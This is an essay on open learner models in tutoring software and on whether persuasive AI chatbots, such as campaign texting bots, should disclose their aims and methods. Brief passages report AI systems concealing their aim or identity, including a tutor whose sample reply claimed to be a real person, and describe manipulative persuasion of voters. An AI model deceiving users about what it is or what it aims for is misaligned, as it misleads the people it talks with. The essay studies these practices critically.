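# Open Learner Models and Disclosure of Persuasive Intent as Conditions for Legitimate Influence

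## Influence, models of a person, and what can be disclosed

An open learner model shows a learner what a tutoring system has inferred about what she knows, what she misunderstands and what she needs next. Disclosure of persuasive intent is a proposal that any AI system trying to change someone's mind should tell the person so, and say in which direction and by what method. Education researchers have worked on open learner models since the 1990s. The proposals on persuasive intent are newer, and they are urgent largely because of chatbots that argue for candidates and policies. The literatures on the two practices are largely separate, but both practices give a person information about a system that is influencing her beliefs, and both may lead people to think that influence is acceptable as long as the person can see it.

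### A tutor and a campaign chatbot

Maya, a hypothetical pupil, is learning to add fractions with a tutoring program. She writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, but the right answer is 5/6. Adding the tops (1 + 1) and the bottoms (2 + 3) separately gives exactly her answer, so the program records that she probably follows this rule and chooses the next exercise to correct it: which is larger, 2/5 or 1/2? If she works out that 2/5 is smaller, she has reason to doubt her answer, because the sum is less than one of the numbers she added.

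Maya is invented, but her mistake is common. *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions* (Gabriel, Coché and colleagues, 2013) gives 1/4 + 1/2 = 2/6 as a typical error of pupils who treat the top and bottom of a fraction as two separate whole numbers. The counter-example comes from *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (Tariel-Adam, 2026), an analysis of an eight-year course on fractions. Tariel-Adam would pair it with a situation in which adding tops and bottoms is correct. A footballer who scores one penalty out of two and then one out of three has scored two out of five. Maya's rule works for combining scores in this way, so a program that records only "wrong rule" has an incomplete model of her.

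Eedi, an online mathematics platform used by hundreds of UK secondary schools, works in much this way. Its multiple-choice questions tie each wrong option to a particular misconception, so a single answer yields a guess about what the pupil believes. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) describes how the platform then responds with hints, short videos and follow-up questions. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a 2025 trial with pupils aged 13 to 15, in which a generative AI model received that guess and drafted chat messages meant to lead pupils to find their own mistakes.

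Suppose a campaign chatbot texts a voter about a ballot measure that would raise property tax to pay for new bus lines. The voter replies that her mother owns a house and lives on a small pension. The program records a worry about cost, particularly for older homeowners, and opens its next message with the measure's exemption for pensioners. For a different voter, it would have opened with faster buses.

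This case is also invented, but real campaigns texted voters with such programs before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The bots learn what each voter wants from a representative, and campaigns use the answers to shape later messages, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political trains such agents for Democratic campaigns, told CBS News in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that an agent can listen to a voter and then relate her experiences to the cause it works for. Another vendor, Convos, scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign).

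The tutor and the chatbot both use what a person writes to build a record of what she believes or cares about. They then use the record to choose the next message, aiming for a particular change in her beliefs. The record is called a learner model in teaching and usually a user model elsewhere. The next section explains how systems compute a learner model.

The two cases differ in their subject and in whose interests the program serves. Maya can check with a drawing that 2/5 is less than 1/2, and nobody gains if she keeps getting it wrong. In the voter's case, informed people disagree about bus lines, and the chatbot serves one side. These differences are important, but they don't settle the question, because neither concerns what Maya or the voter has been told about the program, which is what disclosure would change.

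Some readers will resist calling Maya's tutor persuasive. Educators have shared this unease, partly because they fear indoctrination. NARST's *Changing and Measuring Attitudes in the Science Classroom* answers that persuasion and instruction both aim to establish beliefs that the learner holds together with the argument and evidence for them. In *Teaching as Persuasion*, Alexander, Fives and colleagues (2002) framed sixth- and seventh-grade lessons on Galileo as persuasion. Those pupils differed from pupils in other science classes in knowledge, beliefs and interest. Teacher-led lessons did more to change knowledge, and student-led lessons did more to change beliefs. The experiment suggests that some teaching can accurately be described as persuasion, though it can't show that all teaching is.

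### Persuasion, manipulation and legitimate influence

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat influence as the broadest term and persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person can, at least in theory, resist, which separates it from coercion. Other writers count threats as persuasion, or limit the term to good arguments. The 2024 definition falls between these and suits the two cases best, because it lets us call both programs persuasive without praising or condemning either.

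El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Maya's counter-example is rational persuasion. So is the message about pensioners, provided that the exemption exists and covers people like the voter's mother. If the chatbot had learned that the voter worries about her mother, and used that to make her fear that her mother would be stranded at home, that would be manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that many real exchanges mix the two, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the medical evidence and also shames the client about their body. Accurate information can also be a borderline case,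 because someone has to choose which facts to present.

This definition of manipulation rightly leaves out concealment, because manipulation can be hidden or open. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), equates manipulation with hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. On that definition, disclosed influence would automatically stop counting as manipulation, and the case for transparency would rest only on how the word is defined. The definition also fits some ordinary cases badly. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the goal, and many people would still call the nagging manipulative. Some philosophers reply that the influencer's intention must be hidden, but the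 teenager's intention is open too. Theories of why manipulation is wrong come later, with the argument about legitimacy.

Influence is legitimate if it does not wrong the person influenced, whether or not it does her good. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who follows sound advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The advice did harm, but the adviser may have wronged nobody. Influence can also wrong someone it helps. If a program got Maya to the right answer by telling her that all her classmates had laughed at her old one, she would learn to add fractions but would still have reason to complain.

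Whether persuasion requires intent is disputed. NARST counts the source's conscious intent among the marks of persuasion. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, accept that persuasion between people usually requires intent, but define AI persuasion without it, as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA and in 2022 came to believe it was sentient. Google did not want to convince him of this, and Burtell and Woodside think it is hard to know whether to attribute intent to the model. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly mention intent when they describe rational persuasion between people, but define persuasive AI outputs by what those outputs are likely to do.

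If persuasion can happen without intent, a rule requiring systems to disclose their persuasive intent will miss some persuasion, because in a case like Lemoine's there is no plan to report. Disclosure is easier for Maya's tutor and the campaign chatbot because people built an aim into each of them, and one could read it in the instructions or in the rule that selects the next exercise. It seems best to use "persuasion" for both kinds of case and "persuasive intent" only for an aim that a person holds or has built into a system.

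### What a system can disclose

People who ask for transparency from a persuasive system may want different kinds of disclosure. A system can disclose that it is an AI, what it has on record about the person, what its designers or instructions direct it to persuade the person of, or the method it uses to do so. The table gives possible wordings for the two cases.

| What the system discloses | Maya's tutor | The campaign chatbot |
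|---|---|---|
| Identity | You are working with an AI program. | You are texting with an AI program. |
| Its model of the person | You probably add tops and bottoms separately. | You worry about what the tax would cost pensioners. Your support score is 35 out of 100. |
| Its aim | You should come to see that this rule fails for sums. | You should vote for the measure. |
| Its method | This exercise gives a case where your rule produces an impossible answer. | This message opens with the exemption because it answers your worry. |

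Each of these can be disclosed without the others. KERA News reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. A bot can comply without mentioning scores or goals. When CBS News asked a demonstration bot from Convos whether it was a campaign worker, the bot replied that it was a digital assistant created to help share information from the campaign. The reply was honest about the bot's identity but revealed little about its aim, though the campaign's name gives a voter a good hint.

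An experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separates these kinds of disclosure more clearly. They had 1,500 UK adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy. Its instructions told it to persuade the user and forbade it to admit this. One group saw a prominent label identifying the bot as an AI, but no statement of its aim. Another group saw the same label along with the position the bot would argue for, the kinds of evidence it would use, and the text of its instructions, including the order to conceal its goal. This fuller disclosure covered the bot's aim and method, but it could not include what the bot would infer from a participant's replies, because participants read it before they had written any.

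The LearnLM trial is nearly the reverse case, because the mathematics tutor's aim was obvious to pupils but the model's identity was withheld. The model was instructed not to let students know that it was a bot, and one of the sample replies for rude pupils included a reminder that they were speaking to a real person. However, when the researchers asked for consent, they explained that tutors might rely on AI support, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced every message before it reached a pupil.

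A system could also show a person its model of them without disclosing how it uses that model. Maya might see "adds tops and bottoms separately" listed as a likely misconception without learning that the program chose her next question for that reason. The voter might see her score of 35 without knowing what the campaign does with it. At present, such records often go to someone other than the person they describe. Eedi gives teachers a dashboard of individual pupils' misconceptions, and Convos sends its scores to the campaign, which uses them to decide whom to contact again.

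A system can also disclose only its method. A tutor might say that it will ask questions and never give answers, without naming the belief it is targeting. A chatbot might promise facts and studies without disclosing that they will all favour one side.

This independence weakens as the description of the method becomes more detailed. The card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment described the method in general terms, as facts, evidence, data points and expert opinions, so it revealed nothing about any particular reader. A message such as "we are telling you about the exemption because you mentioned your mother" describes the method exactly and so reveals part of the model. The European Union's rules on political advertising fall between these two. People targeted using personal data must be told the main parameters and the logic behind their selection. The rules do not cover chatbots,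 as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out.

Open learner models mainly disclose the system's model of the person. *TrueLearn* (2023), a paper on software for recommending learning materials, defines one as a learner model made accessible to the learner it represents or to others such as teachers and parents. According to *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018), designers have usually wanted to get learners to reflect on and assess their own knowledge, and to make the model more accurate by letting learners correct it. Neither purpose has much to do with warning anyone about influence. Maya's tutor could serve both purposes well without ever telling her why it asked about 2/5 and 1/2, presumably because everyone takes the aim of a mathematics lesson for granted.

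Proposals for disclosing persuasive intent concern the aim and method of the influence. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told KERA News that campaigns should immediately tell voters that they are talking to persuasive bots. Disclosing that the bots are persuasive goes beyond what the laws in California and North Dakota require. It also goes beyond Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which since 2 August 2026 has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI.

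Both practices raise the question of whether any of this disclosure, with or without the person's consent, is necessary or sufficient for legitimate influence. Disclosure is necessary if influence without it always wrongs the person. Maya's case casts doubt on that claim, because it is hard to say how the tutor wrongs her by setting a well-chosen exercise without telling her the reason. Disclosure is sufficient if influence that comes with it never wrongs the person. The campaign chatbot is the harder case for this claim, because it could tell the voter its aim, its method and her score, and still play on her fear for her mother. Consent complicates both claims, since the voter can text STOP, while Maya may have had no say in the quiz her teacher assigned.

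## How a tutoring system builds a model of a learner and shows it

To choose its question about 2/5 and 1/2, Maya's tutor needs a representation of how to add fractions, a record of what Maya seems to know, and rules for deciding what to ask next. Researchers call these the domain model, the learner model and the teaching strategy. In *Learner Control* (2001), the computer scientist Judy Kay describes these three and the interface as parts of the classic design, and warns that the boundaries between them are not always clear. For example, a designer could store "adds tops and bottoms separately" either as a fact about Maya or as a faulty version of the addition rule that any pupil might hold.

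The teaching strategy commonly uses the learner model to decide when to move a pupil to the next topic, when to interrupt with advice, which problem to set, and how to word an explanation using only ideas the pupil already has (VanLehn, 1987, *Student Modelling*). One error in the model can therefore cause several bad decisions. If the program wrongly records that Maya understands common denominators, it may move her on too early and then give her hints that she can't follow.

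### Missing knowledge and mistaken rules

The simplest learner models treat a pupil's knowledge as a subset of an expert's. Researchers call this an overlay model, and VanLehn compares it to a sheet of paper with holes that let only some of the expert's knowledge show through. For fraction addition, the expert's list might include finding a common denominator, rewriting both fractions and adding the numerators. The program gives each item a mark or a weight. Maya would probably get credit for adding the numerators but not for finding the common denominator.

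An overlay can't record that Maya adds the denominators, because no expert does that, so she looks the same as a pupil who has no idea how to start. To tell the two apart, the designer also needs a list of misconceptions, which the early literature calls bugs. The program then searches for bugs that, combined with the expert's knowledge, would produce the pupil's answers.

Compiling such a list is slow. Researchers analysed several thousand subtraction tests by hand to find 104 bugs for Debuggy, a program by Richard Burton and John Seely Brown. A theory of how pupils learn subtraction later predicted further bugs, some of which fitted the pupils' answers much better. VanLehn warns that if a pupil's bug is missing from the list, the program will try to explain her answers with a combination of other bugs and may misdiagnose her completely. Another program, ACM, built its bugs as it went along,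 each from one action and a set of conditions for taking it. Three actions and ten conditions would give about 3,000 bugs, though someone still has to choose the conditions.

Diagnosis also depends on how much of the pupil's work the program can see. If Maya had typed 2/4 for 1/2 + 1/2, she might have either added the bottoms or multiplied them. For 1/2 + 1/3, those two rules give different answers, 2/5 and 2/6, so her answer is much more informative. A program that could see every line of her working would depend less on a lucky choice of question.

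Some widely used tutors hardly look for misconceptions. The cognitive tutors, mathematics and programming tutors from Carnegie Mellon University, include courses that about 150 American schools used in 1999–2000. According to *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000), these tutors generally reject a step they don't recognise and leave the pupil to work out what went wrong. Such a tutor might teach Maya well, but it couldn't show her a sentence about adding the bottoms, because an open learner model can only show what the program has recorded.

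### From an answer to an estimate

For each skill, a cognitive tutor keeps an estimate of the probability that the pupil has learned it. It updates the estimate by Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, introduced and that many other researchers have since used. The method treats a skill as either learned or not learned, with nothing in between, and it needs four numbers. Suppose that these are the numbers for Maya and the skill of adding fractions with different denominators:

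- **Prior (L), 0.40:** the probability that she has already learned the skill.
- **Slip (S), 0.10:** the probability that she answers wrongly even though she has learned it.
- **Guess (G), 0.20:** the probability that she answers correctly even though she hasn't.
- **Learning rate (T), 0.15:** the probability that she learns the skill during any one attempt, if she hadn't before.

Of 100 pupils with the same numbers as Maya, 40 would have learned the skill, and 4 of them would slip and answer wrongly. The other 60 would not have learned it, and 48 of them would fail to guess the answer. Only 4 of the 52 pupils who answered wrongly would therefore have learned the skill, so Maya's wrong answer lowers her probability from 0.40 to 4/52, or about 0.08. The method then adds 15% of the remaining 0.92 to allow for the chance that she learned the skill from the attempt, which brings her new estimate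 to about 0.22.

If she had answered correctly, she would have been one of 48 pupils with right answers, 36 of whom have learned the skill. That gives 0.75, and adding 15% of the remaining 0.25 brings the estimate to about 0.79. In general:

- After a right answer, L′ = L(1 − S) / (L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G).
- After a wrong answer, L′ = LS / (LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)).
- In both cases, the new estimate is L′ + (1 − L′)T.

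The new estimate becomes the prior for the next question. Three right answers in a row would take Maya from 0.22 to 0.62, then 0.90, then 0.98. Cognitive tutors count a skill as mastered at 0.95, so she would need all three.

Some properties of the estimate would surprise a pupil who watched it change. A formula in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013) implies that with Maya's numbers, wrong answers alone could never push the estimate below about 0.17. This is because the method assumes the same chance of learning from every attempt, right or wrong. A pupil who started at 0.10 and got the first question wrong would see her estimate rise to 0.16. If a designer chooses slip and guess rates that add up to more than 1, right answers lower the estimate and wrong answers raise it. The method also assumes that nobody forgets a skill.

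The four numbers come largely from other students. Corbett and colleagues fit them to the answers of a representative group, then adjust them for each new student according to how many errors she has made. Maya's 0.22 therefore depends partly on other students' answers, and she couldn't reproduce it from her own alone.

### What the learner sees

The most common display in an open learner model is the skill meter, a set of bars. Cognitive tutors show one bar for each rule, shade it according to the probability that the student knows the rule, and add a tick at mastery. Maya's bar would be about a fifth full, which means the tutor estimates a one in five chance that she has learned the whole skill. She might misread this as knowing a fifth of the topic, but knowledge tracing treats each skill as either learned or not learned.

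Other bars do show how much of a topic the student has covered. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a language for querying databases, models students with hundreds of constraints that a correct answer must satisfy. Bull and Kay (2013), in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, explain that showing them all meaningfully would be hard, so the tutor condenses them into six bars. Green shows what the student has got right, red what she has got wrong, and white what she has yet to cover. The bars are easy to read, but they don't show which constraint she broke.

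Concept maps and trees also show how topics are related. Maya might see "adding fractions" as a dim circle joined to a bright one for "equivalent fractions", and decide to start from what she knows. In an overlay model, however, the links come from the expert, and she may not connect the two topics at all. *Negotiated learner modelling to maintain today’s learner models* (Bull, 2016) compares several of the eight displays in the Next-TELL system. Next-TELL's network of skills gives a quick overall impression but makes the details harder to pick out. Its word cloud prints the strongest skills in large blue letters and the weakest in large black ones, so a pupil who was middling at everything would see mostly small print.

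The display closest to Maya's case is a plain sentence from OLMlets, a program that students use alongside their university courses. It turns multiple-choice answers into statements such as "You may believe that denominators are added when adding fractions." Maya could recognise herself in that sentence or deny it, which would be hard to do with a bar. The drawback is that only the word "may" expresses uncertainty. *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models* (Tanimoto, 2005) discusses models that spread probability over several conceptions of a topic. For Maya, such a model might give 0.7 to adding the denominators, 0.2 to the correct method and 0.1 to something else. Designers have to translate both the probabilities and the names of the conceptions for her, since experts wrote those names for teachers.

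These displays don't necessarily show how much evidence lies behind an entry. If Maya got one question right and the next one wrong, her estimate would be 0.42, which looks the same on a skill meter as the 0.40 she had before she answered anything. Some systems therefore list the evidence. Next-TELL shows each item with its weight and its source, which may be a teacher, the student, another student or an automatic assessment. It doesn't state how certain an entry is, but users can judge this from the list. *Enhancing learning by Open Learner Model (OLM) driven data design* (Kay, Bartimote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Java programming course in which students click on a coloured cell to see which activities determined its shade. A student who had a lot of help with the quizzes may then realise that the shade overstates their knowledge.

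Evidence lists simplify too, because they often record activity and leave the learner to decide what it shows about her knowledge. SIV, a display for a course on interface design, drew partly on an online lecture system that inferred whether a student had "attended" each slide by comparing the time she spent on it with the length of the audio. Students differed in how much they relied on each source. A list of activities also doesn't explain how the system calculates a score from them. Kay and colleagues treat explaining that calculation as a further level of openness.

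Tanimoto worries that designers will avoid these difficulties by leaving out of the model whatever is hard to explain, until it contains little more than test scores. Kay and colleagues advise university teachers to first design the display they want students to see, and then collect the data it needs. This approach could also lead to simple models, but less would be lost, because their models mainly inform students and aren't needed to choose anyone's next exercise. A model that simple would be a serious problem for Maya's tutor, which has to identify her misconception to choose her next question.

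### Why designers opened the model

Learner models were originally meant for teachers and tutoring programs, not learners. In 1974 John Self, a British researcher on AI in education, described a student model as a way for a human teacher or the program to determine how much a student knows. By 1988 he thought that building a complete and correct model was intractable, but that designers could avoid having to do so. He argued that a program needs only the information that affects its teaching, and that it can involve the learner in finding that information. Self also held that students have a right to see data about themselves. Kay and colleagues credit him with the broad idea of the open learner model, and note that he later distinguished 15 forms of openness.

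During the 1990s Judy Kay developed a more demanding version of the idea, called scrutability. A system is scrutable if a user can find out what it believes about her and how that belief changed what she was given. ("Belief" is the field's usual word for an entry in the model, and can mean just a stored estimate.) Kay defines a scrutable learner model as one that lets the learner see both the model and the processes that led to its conclusions. To make this possible, her software keeps each piece of evidence and its source instead of just overwriting old scores.

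Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, gives an example from outside teaching. Jane reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why its model of her includes a liking for films about a dolphin called Flipper. If the system has kept its evidence, she can find out that she once rated several such films highly. The answers to questions about what the newspaper selects depend on its own mechanisms as well as on its model of her.

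In 2007 Susan Bull and Judy Kay brought this work together in a framework called SMILI, short for "Student Models that Invite the Learner In". It sets out questions for describing any open learner model: what is open, how the system presents it, who controls access, and which purposes each feature serves. Few designers filled in its detailed tables, and in 2016 Bull and Kay offered a shorter version. SMILI has probably had most influence on how researchers define open learner models and think about their purposes. Bull and Kay's 2013 chapter lists eleven purposes, and Bull later gave five main aims for students: access to the data held about them, a more accurate model, reflection, planning and trust.

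Access to one's own data is a matter of rights, so if Maya is entitled to see what the program has recorded about her, she is entitled to see it whether or not it helps her with fractions. Kay calls the user's sense of control the strongest reason for scrutability. She supports this with the 1995 European data protection directive, since replaced by the GDPR, which required that people be given their personal data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source. Kay concedes that learners may go for long periods without looking at their models and may not want the extra work, but she argues that they should be able to take control when they choose. This is a good answer if the case for open models rests on rights, but a poor one if it rests on helping people learn, because learners can't learn from a model they don't look at.

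Reflection and planning are reasons of the second kind. Maya might read the sentence about denominators and test it with a drawing, or use her skill meter to decide what to revise. The next section describes experiments that test whether pupils do this and learn more as a result. If the experiments had shown no benefit, these reasons would no longer hold, but the right of access would remain.

Accuracy and trust belong partly to both kinds. A more accurate model should lead to better exercises, and Maya can correct mistakes the program can't detect. But she also has a claim not to be misdescribed, particularly if her teacher reads the same record. Greater trust might make her more willing to follow the tutor's suggestions. As a matter of her rights, though, an open model should help her find out whether the tutor deserves her trust, and sometimes it won't. Kay adds that programmers are more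 accountable if they know learners will be able to inspect the model.

### What most open models leave closed

Even scrutable models usually don't explain the teaching strategy. Kay and colleagues list questions that such a model should help a learner answer: why the system rates her knowledge at this level, which activities determine the rating, whether she can trust it, and what she can do to improve it. A learner who could answer all these questions about the rating might still not know how the tutor uses it, or what the next exercise is supposed to make her think. Explaining the teaching strategy isn't among the eleven purposes in Bull and Kay's list either.

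The learner model and the tutor's aims overlap, so this limit is not absolute. Kay points out that a skill meter shows learners the current learning goals. Maya can tell from her skill meter that the program is meant to teach her to add fractions, but she can't tell what any particular exercise is for.

Kay reported in 2001 that researchers had begun to argue for opening the teaching strategy too, but she called this a new and little explored area. One technical difficulty is that the strategy is closely tied to every other part of the system. Another difficulty is that some methods stop working once people know about them. Tanimoto's example is essay-marking software that counts words and ignores their order, so a student who knew this could submit gibberish containing the right vocabulary. Maya's exercise might also stop working if the tutor announced beforehand that 2/5 is smaller than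 1/2, because she would have little left to discover. This is a reason to delay the explanation until she has answered, but not to withhold it altogether.

A few systems explain part of what they do with the learner model. *Scrutable adaptive texts* are teaching pages that adapt to the reader and let her see how they have changed. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes Tutor3, an example from the University of Sydney, and gives a reason for such explanations beyond privacy and learning: electronic teachers should be able to explain their actions in terms of what really drives them.

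A student starts Tutor3 by answering questions about her background, interests and goals, including whether she wants to learn the material or revise it. Each passage in a lesson can have a condition, and the program includes the passage only if her answers meet it. At the bottom of every adapted page, she can follow a link to see how the page was adapted. The link opens a list of the answers that affected the page. For each answer, she can open a second copy of the page with the text her answer added marked in green and the text it excluded marked in red. She can then change the answer and see how the page changes. Bull describes a related system with even more direct explanations, such as "This was included because your level was: basic."

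These explanations are simple in principle, but people had trouble finding them. In a field trial of the first version, 113 students registered and 29% explored the adaptation. Of those, 27% (about nine people) checked what the program had included or left out. The researchers later asked five people to work through part of a computing course in Tutor3 as an imaginary student called Fred. Three needed help to find the link to the explanation, and a fourth saw it only because a browser fault opened it. They could broadly follow the explanation, though one never worked out how to change Fred's answers. Five people are too few to show how common such problems are, but their difficulties show that a system can be open in principle while its users remain unaware of how it works.

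Tutor3 also had an easier task than Maya's tutor. Its model contained only students' answers about themselves, so it had no inferences to justify, and its rules for including text could be stated in a sentence. Even so, Fred could learn only that a paragraph appeared because he was revising, not why the author thought people who are revising should read it or what the author hoped they would believe afterward.

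## What learners do when they can see and dispute the model

Unlike Tutor3's, most learner models contain inferences, which a learner may dispute. Suppose Maya reads that she probably adds the bottoms of fractions and replies that she only misread the question. She may be right, or she may have the misconception without knowing it. Designers have to decide how the system handles such disputes.

In *Open Learner Models and Learning Analytics Dashboards*, Bodily, Kay and colleagues (2018) reviewed 107 open learner models and found that only 39% let the user contribute to the model. In the rest, a learner who dislikes an entry presumably has to do more exercises to change it.

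### Who has the last word

The skill meters in cognitive tutors are inspect-only. If Maya's bar is too low, she has to keep answering questions until it rises.

A persuadable model offers a quicker way to settle a dispute. In EER-Tutor, which teaches database design, a student who disagrees with a skill meter clicks on it and gets a question about that concept. Bull explains that the student's answers determine whether the entry changes, so the system still makes the final decision. Maya might be asked to add 1/4 and 1/2, and a right answer would support her account. The test shows what she can do now, but not whether the entry was wrong when the system made it, because she may have learned the rule since. That hardly matters for choosing her next exercise, but it would matter if her teacher had already read the entry.

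In a negotiated model, the learner and the system can make the same moves and try to reach agreement, so neither has the final say. In an editable model, the learner has the final say. She picks a new value from a menu or a scale, and the system accepts it. Britland's *Accuracy of a Learner’s Edits, to Their Learner Model* lists reasons a student might edit the model. She may want to skip questions on a topic she already knows, record that she has just grasped something, or lower an estimate that lucky guesses have raised.

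Britland mentions earlier research in which some students felt uncomfortable with total control over the model, and some saw it as an assessment and thought that editing it would be cheating.

### A dispute with Mr Collins

Mr Collins is a program that teaches learners of European Portuguese where to put object pronouns. In *Did I Say What I Think I Said*, Bull and Pain (1995) designed the program's learner model so that the student and the program could each defend their own assessment of what the student knows and challenge the other's. They can negotiate the record of how well the student knows the rules of Portuguese, but not the rules themselves.

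For each rule, the program keeps two ratings on a four-point scale from "very unsure" to "very sure". One is the student's own confidence, averaged over the last five sentences in which she used the rule. The other is the program's confidence that she knows the rule, based on how well she did in those five sentences. *Collaborative Student Modelling in Foreign Language Learning* (Bull, 1997) gives the example of a student who has tried 13 negative sentences and got 9 right, with a strong recent record. For the rule that the pronoun goes before the verb, as in *Não os compra* ("He doesn't buy them"), the program's rating is "very sure" and hers is "unsure".

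Ratings one step apart count as compatible, but these are two steps apart, so the student and the program can discuss them. The student might ask the program to justify its rating, and it could show her recent answers. If they convince her, she can raise her own rating to "almost sure", which settles the dispute. She might instead give evidence the program could not otherwise have, such as that she has forgotten the rule since she last used it. Either side can also propose a compromise. If they still disagree, the program keeps both ratings and shows them to her.

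Keeping both ratings is a sensible way to record a disagreement, because "performs well but feels unsure" is more informative than either rating alone. It is less helpful when the program has to choose the next exercise, since the program must act on one rating or a mixture of the two.

Other systems avoid this difficulty with a preset rule for who wins a disagreement. In xOLM, the student can question a judgement such as "I think you are Level II", ask for the evidence behind it, and object that she misunderstood the goal of an exercise or that the exercise was harder than the system assumes. If the disagreement remains, her challenge succeeds. EI-OSM lets students, teachers and parents add evidence or explanations to the model, such as a note that a visually impaired student took a test in the standard font size. If the student and the teacher can't settle a disagreement, the teacher decides.

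Maya could therefore remove the entry about adding the bottoms by persisting in xOLM, by passing a test in EER-Tutor, or by convincing her teacher in EI-OSM. The teacher seems the best judge of whether Maya misread the question, though a teacher with thirty pupils may not have time for many appeals.

Researchers know little about which arrangement works best. Bull reports 9 participants in the study of Mr Collins, 11 in that of EER-Tutor, and 7 in that of STyLE-OLM, another negotiated model. Students in these studies were generally positive, and those using Mr Collins challenged entries they disagreed with. Most also liked the idea that the program would challenge them. The studies of xOLM (10 participants) and EI-OSM (8 teachers) did not focus on the discussion features. Bull describes most of this research as "quite limited", and none of these studies compared what students learn when different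 parties have the last word.

Negotiation also depends on people being willing to change their minds. While designing Mr Collins, Bull had 13 students place pronouns in 25 Portuguese sentences on paper and say how confident they were in each answer. She then gave them the rules, without saying which answers were wrong, and let them revise. Eight of the 12 students whose results she tabulates changed about half of their wrongly placed pronouns, and the other four changed none. Nobody moved a correct pronoun to a wrong place. Among the students who revised, confidence made little difference to which answers they changed. These results are encouraging, but the students could check their beliefs about Portuguese against a list of rules, and no such list exists for beliefs about oneself.

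### What learners gain from looking

Students look at their models. Long and Aleven, in *Students’ Understanding of Their Student Model*, surveyed 47 American high-school students who had used a cognitive tutor for at least three years, and 28 said they looked at the skill bars after every problem. One of the five students they interviewed said of the bar, "If it goes down, you get mad."

Despite this attention, the students' ratings of their own skills did not reflect the tutor's estimates. For 35 of the students, the researchers picked one skill that the tutor rated as strong (an estimated probability of mastery above 0.6) and one that it rated as weak (below 0.4). They asked each student to rate both from 1 to 7 without the bars in view. The average was 4.97 for the strong skill and 5.16 for the weak one, which is not a significant difference. The students may have been poor judges of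 their own skills, or they may not have recognised the skills' names, some of which their teacher also found confusing.

Thirty of the 47 students said they sometimes disagreed with the bars. Bull and Kay had suggested that such disagreement would prompt students to reflect, but the survey found no evidence of this. Of the students who sometimes disagreed, 63% said they reflected on what they had learned at the end of a section, compared with 76% of those who didn't disagree, and the difference isn't significant. The teacher thought most students just wanted their bars to turn yellow. Long and Aleven proposed asking students to assess themselves before showing them the bars.

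The same two researchers later ran two classroom experiments with a total of 302 seventh and eighth graders who were learning to solve equations. Some pupils had an open model designed to support self-assessment, and some shared control with the tutor over which problem came next. In the first, smaller experiment, pupils with the open model learned more, and sharing control made no difference. In the second, the open model had no overall effect, but it helped pupils who also shared control. This pattern did not appear in the first experiment, so it would take a third experiment to make it convincing, though it is plausible that a model is more useful to pupils who can act on what it shows them.

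Research on SQL-Tutor had similarly mixed results. *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* (Mitrovic and Martin, 2007) reports that less able students who could see their skill meters did significantly better than similar students who could not. It also reports that open models can help students learn to choose better problems. In an earlier experiment with the same tutor, Mitrovic and Martin found a significant difference in test scores only between the less able students in each group, not between the groups as a whole. Weaker students plausibly have more to gain, because they tend to be worse at judging what they know. But an effect that appears only in a subgroup is more likely to be due to chance than one that appears across the whole group.

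Seeing the model can also change how students behave without changing what they learn. Long and Aleven describe a display by Walonoski and Heffernan that plotted each student's actions, which made it obvious when someone was "gaming the system", for example by guessing rapidly until an answer was accepted. Students gamed less but did not learn significantly more. They may have gamed less because they reflected more or because others could see what they were doing.

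The evidence that open models improve learning is positive but patchy. Bodily and colleagues found that 76% of the papers in their review reported some evaluation, a category that included usability tests and opinion surveys as well as controlled experiments.

### Arguing with a chatbot

*Children’s Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008) provides the best evidence that negotiation does something that viewing alone does not. The study tested CALMsystem, a program that lets children discuss their learner models with a chatbot, with 25 children aged 10 and 11, in two sessions three weeks apart totalling two hours. All the children answered multiple-choice questions on six science topics and could see smiley faces showing their own rating of their knowledge of each topic and the program’s estimate. Only 13 could also talk to the chatbot.

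For each topic, the program stored the child's confidence and its own estimate as numbers between 0 and 1. Kerly and Bull added up the gaps between these numbers across the six topics and treated the total as the child's error in self-assessment. The average error for all the children fell from 1.74 to 0.82. It fell by 0.45 for children who could only look at the model, and by 1.35 for those who could negotiate with the chatbot. The number of topics on which child and program disagreed fell by 1.5 in the first group and 3.15 in the second. The difference between the groups was significant on both measures. Extra practice can't explain it, because the children without the chatbot answered more questions, 51 on average compared with 35.

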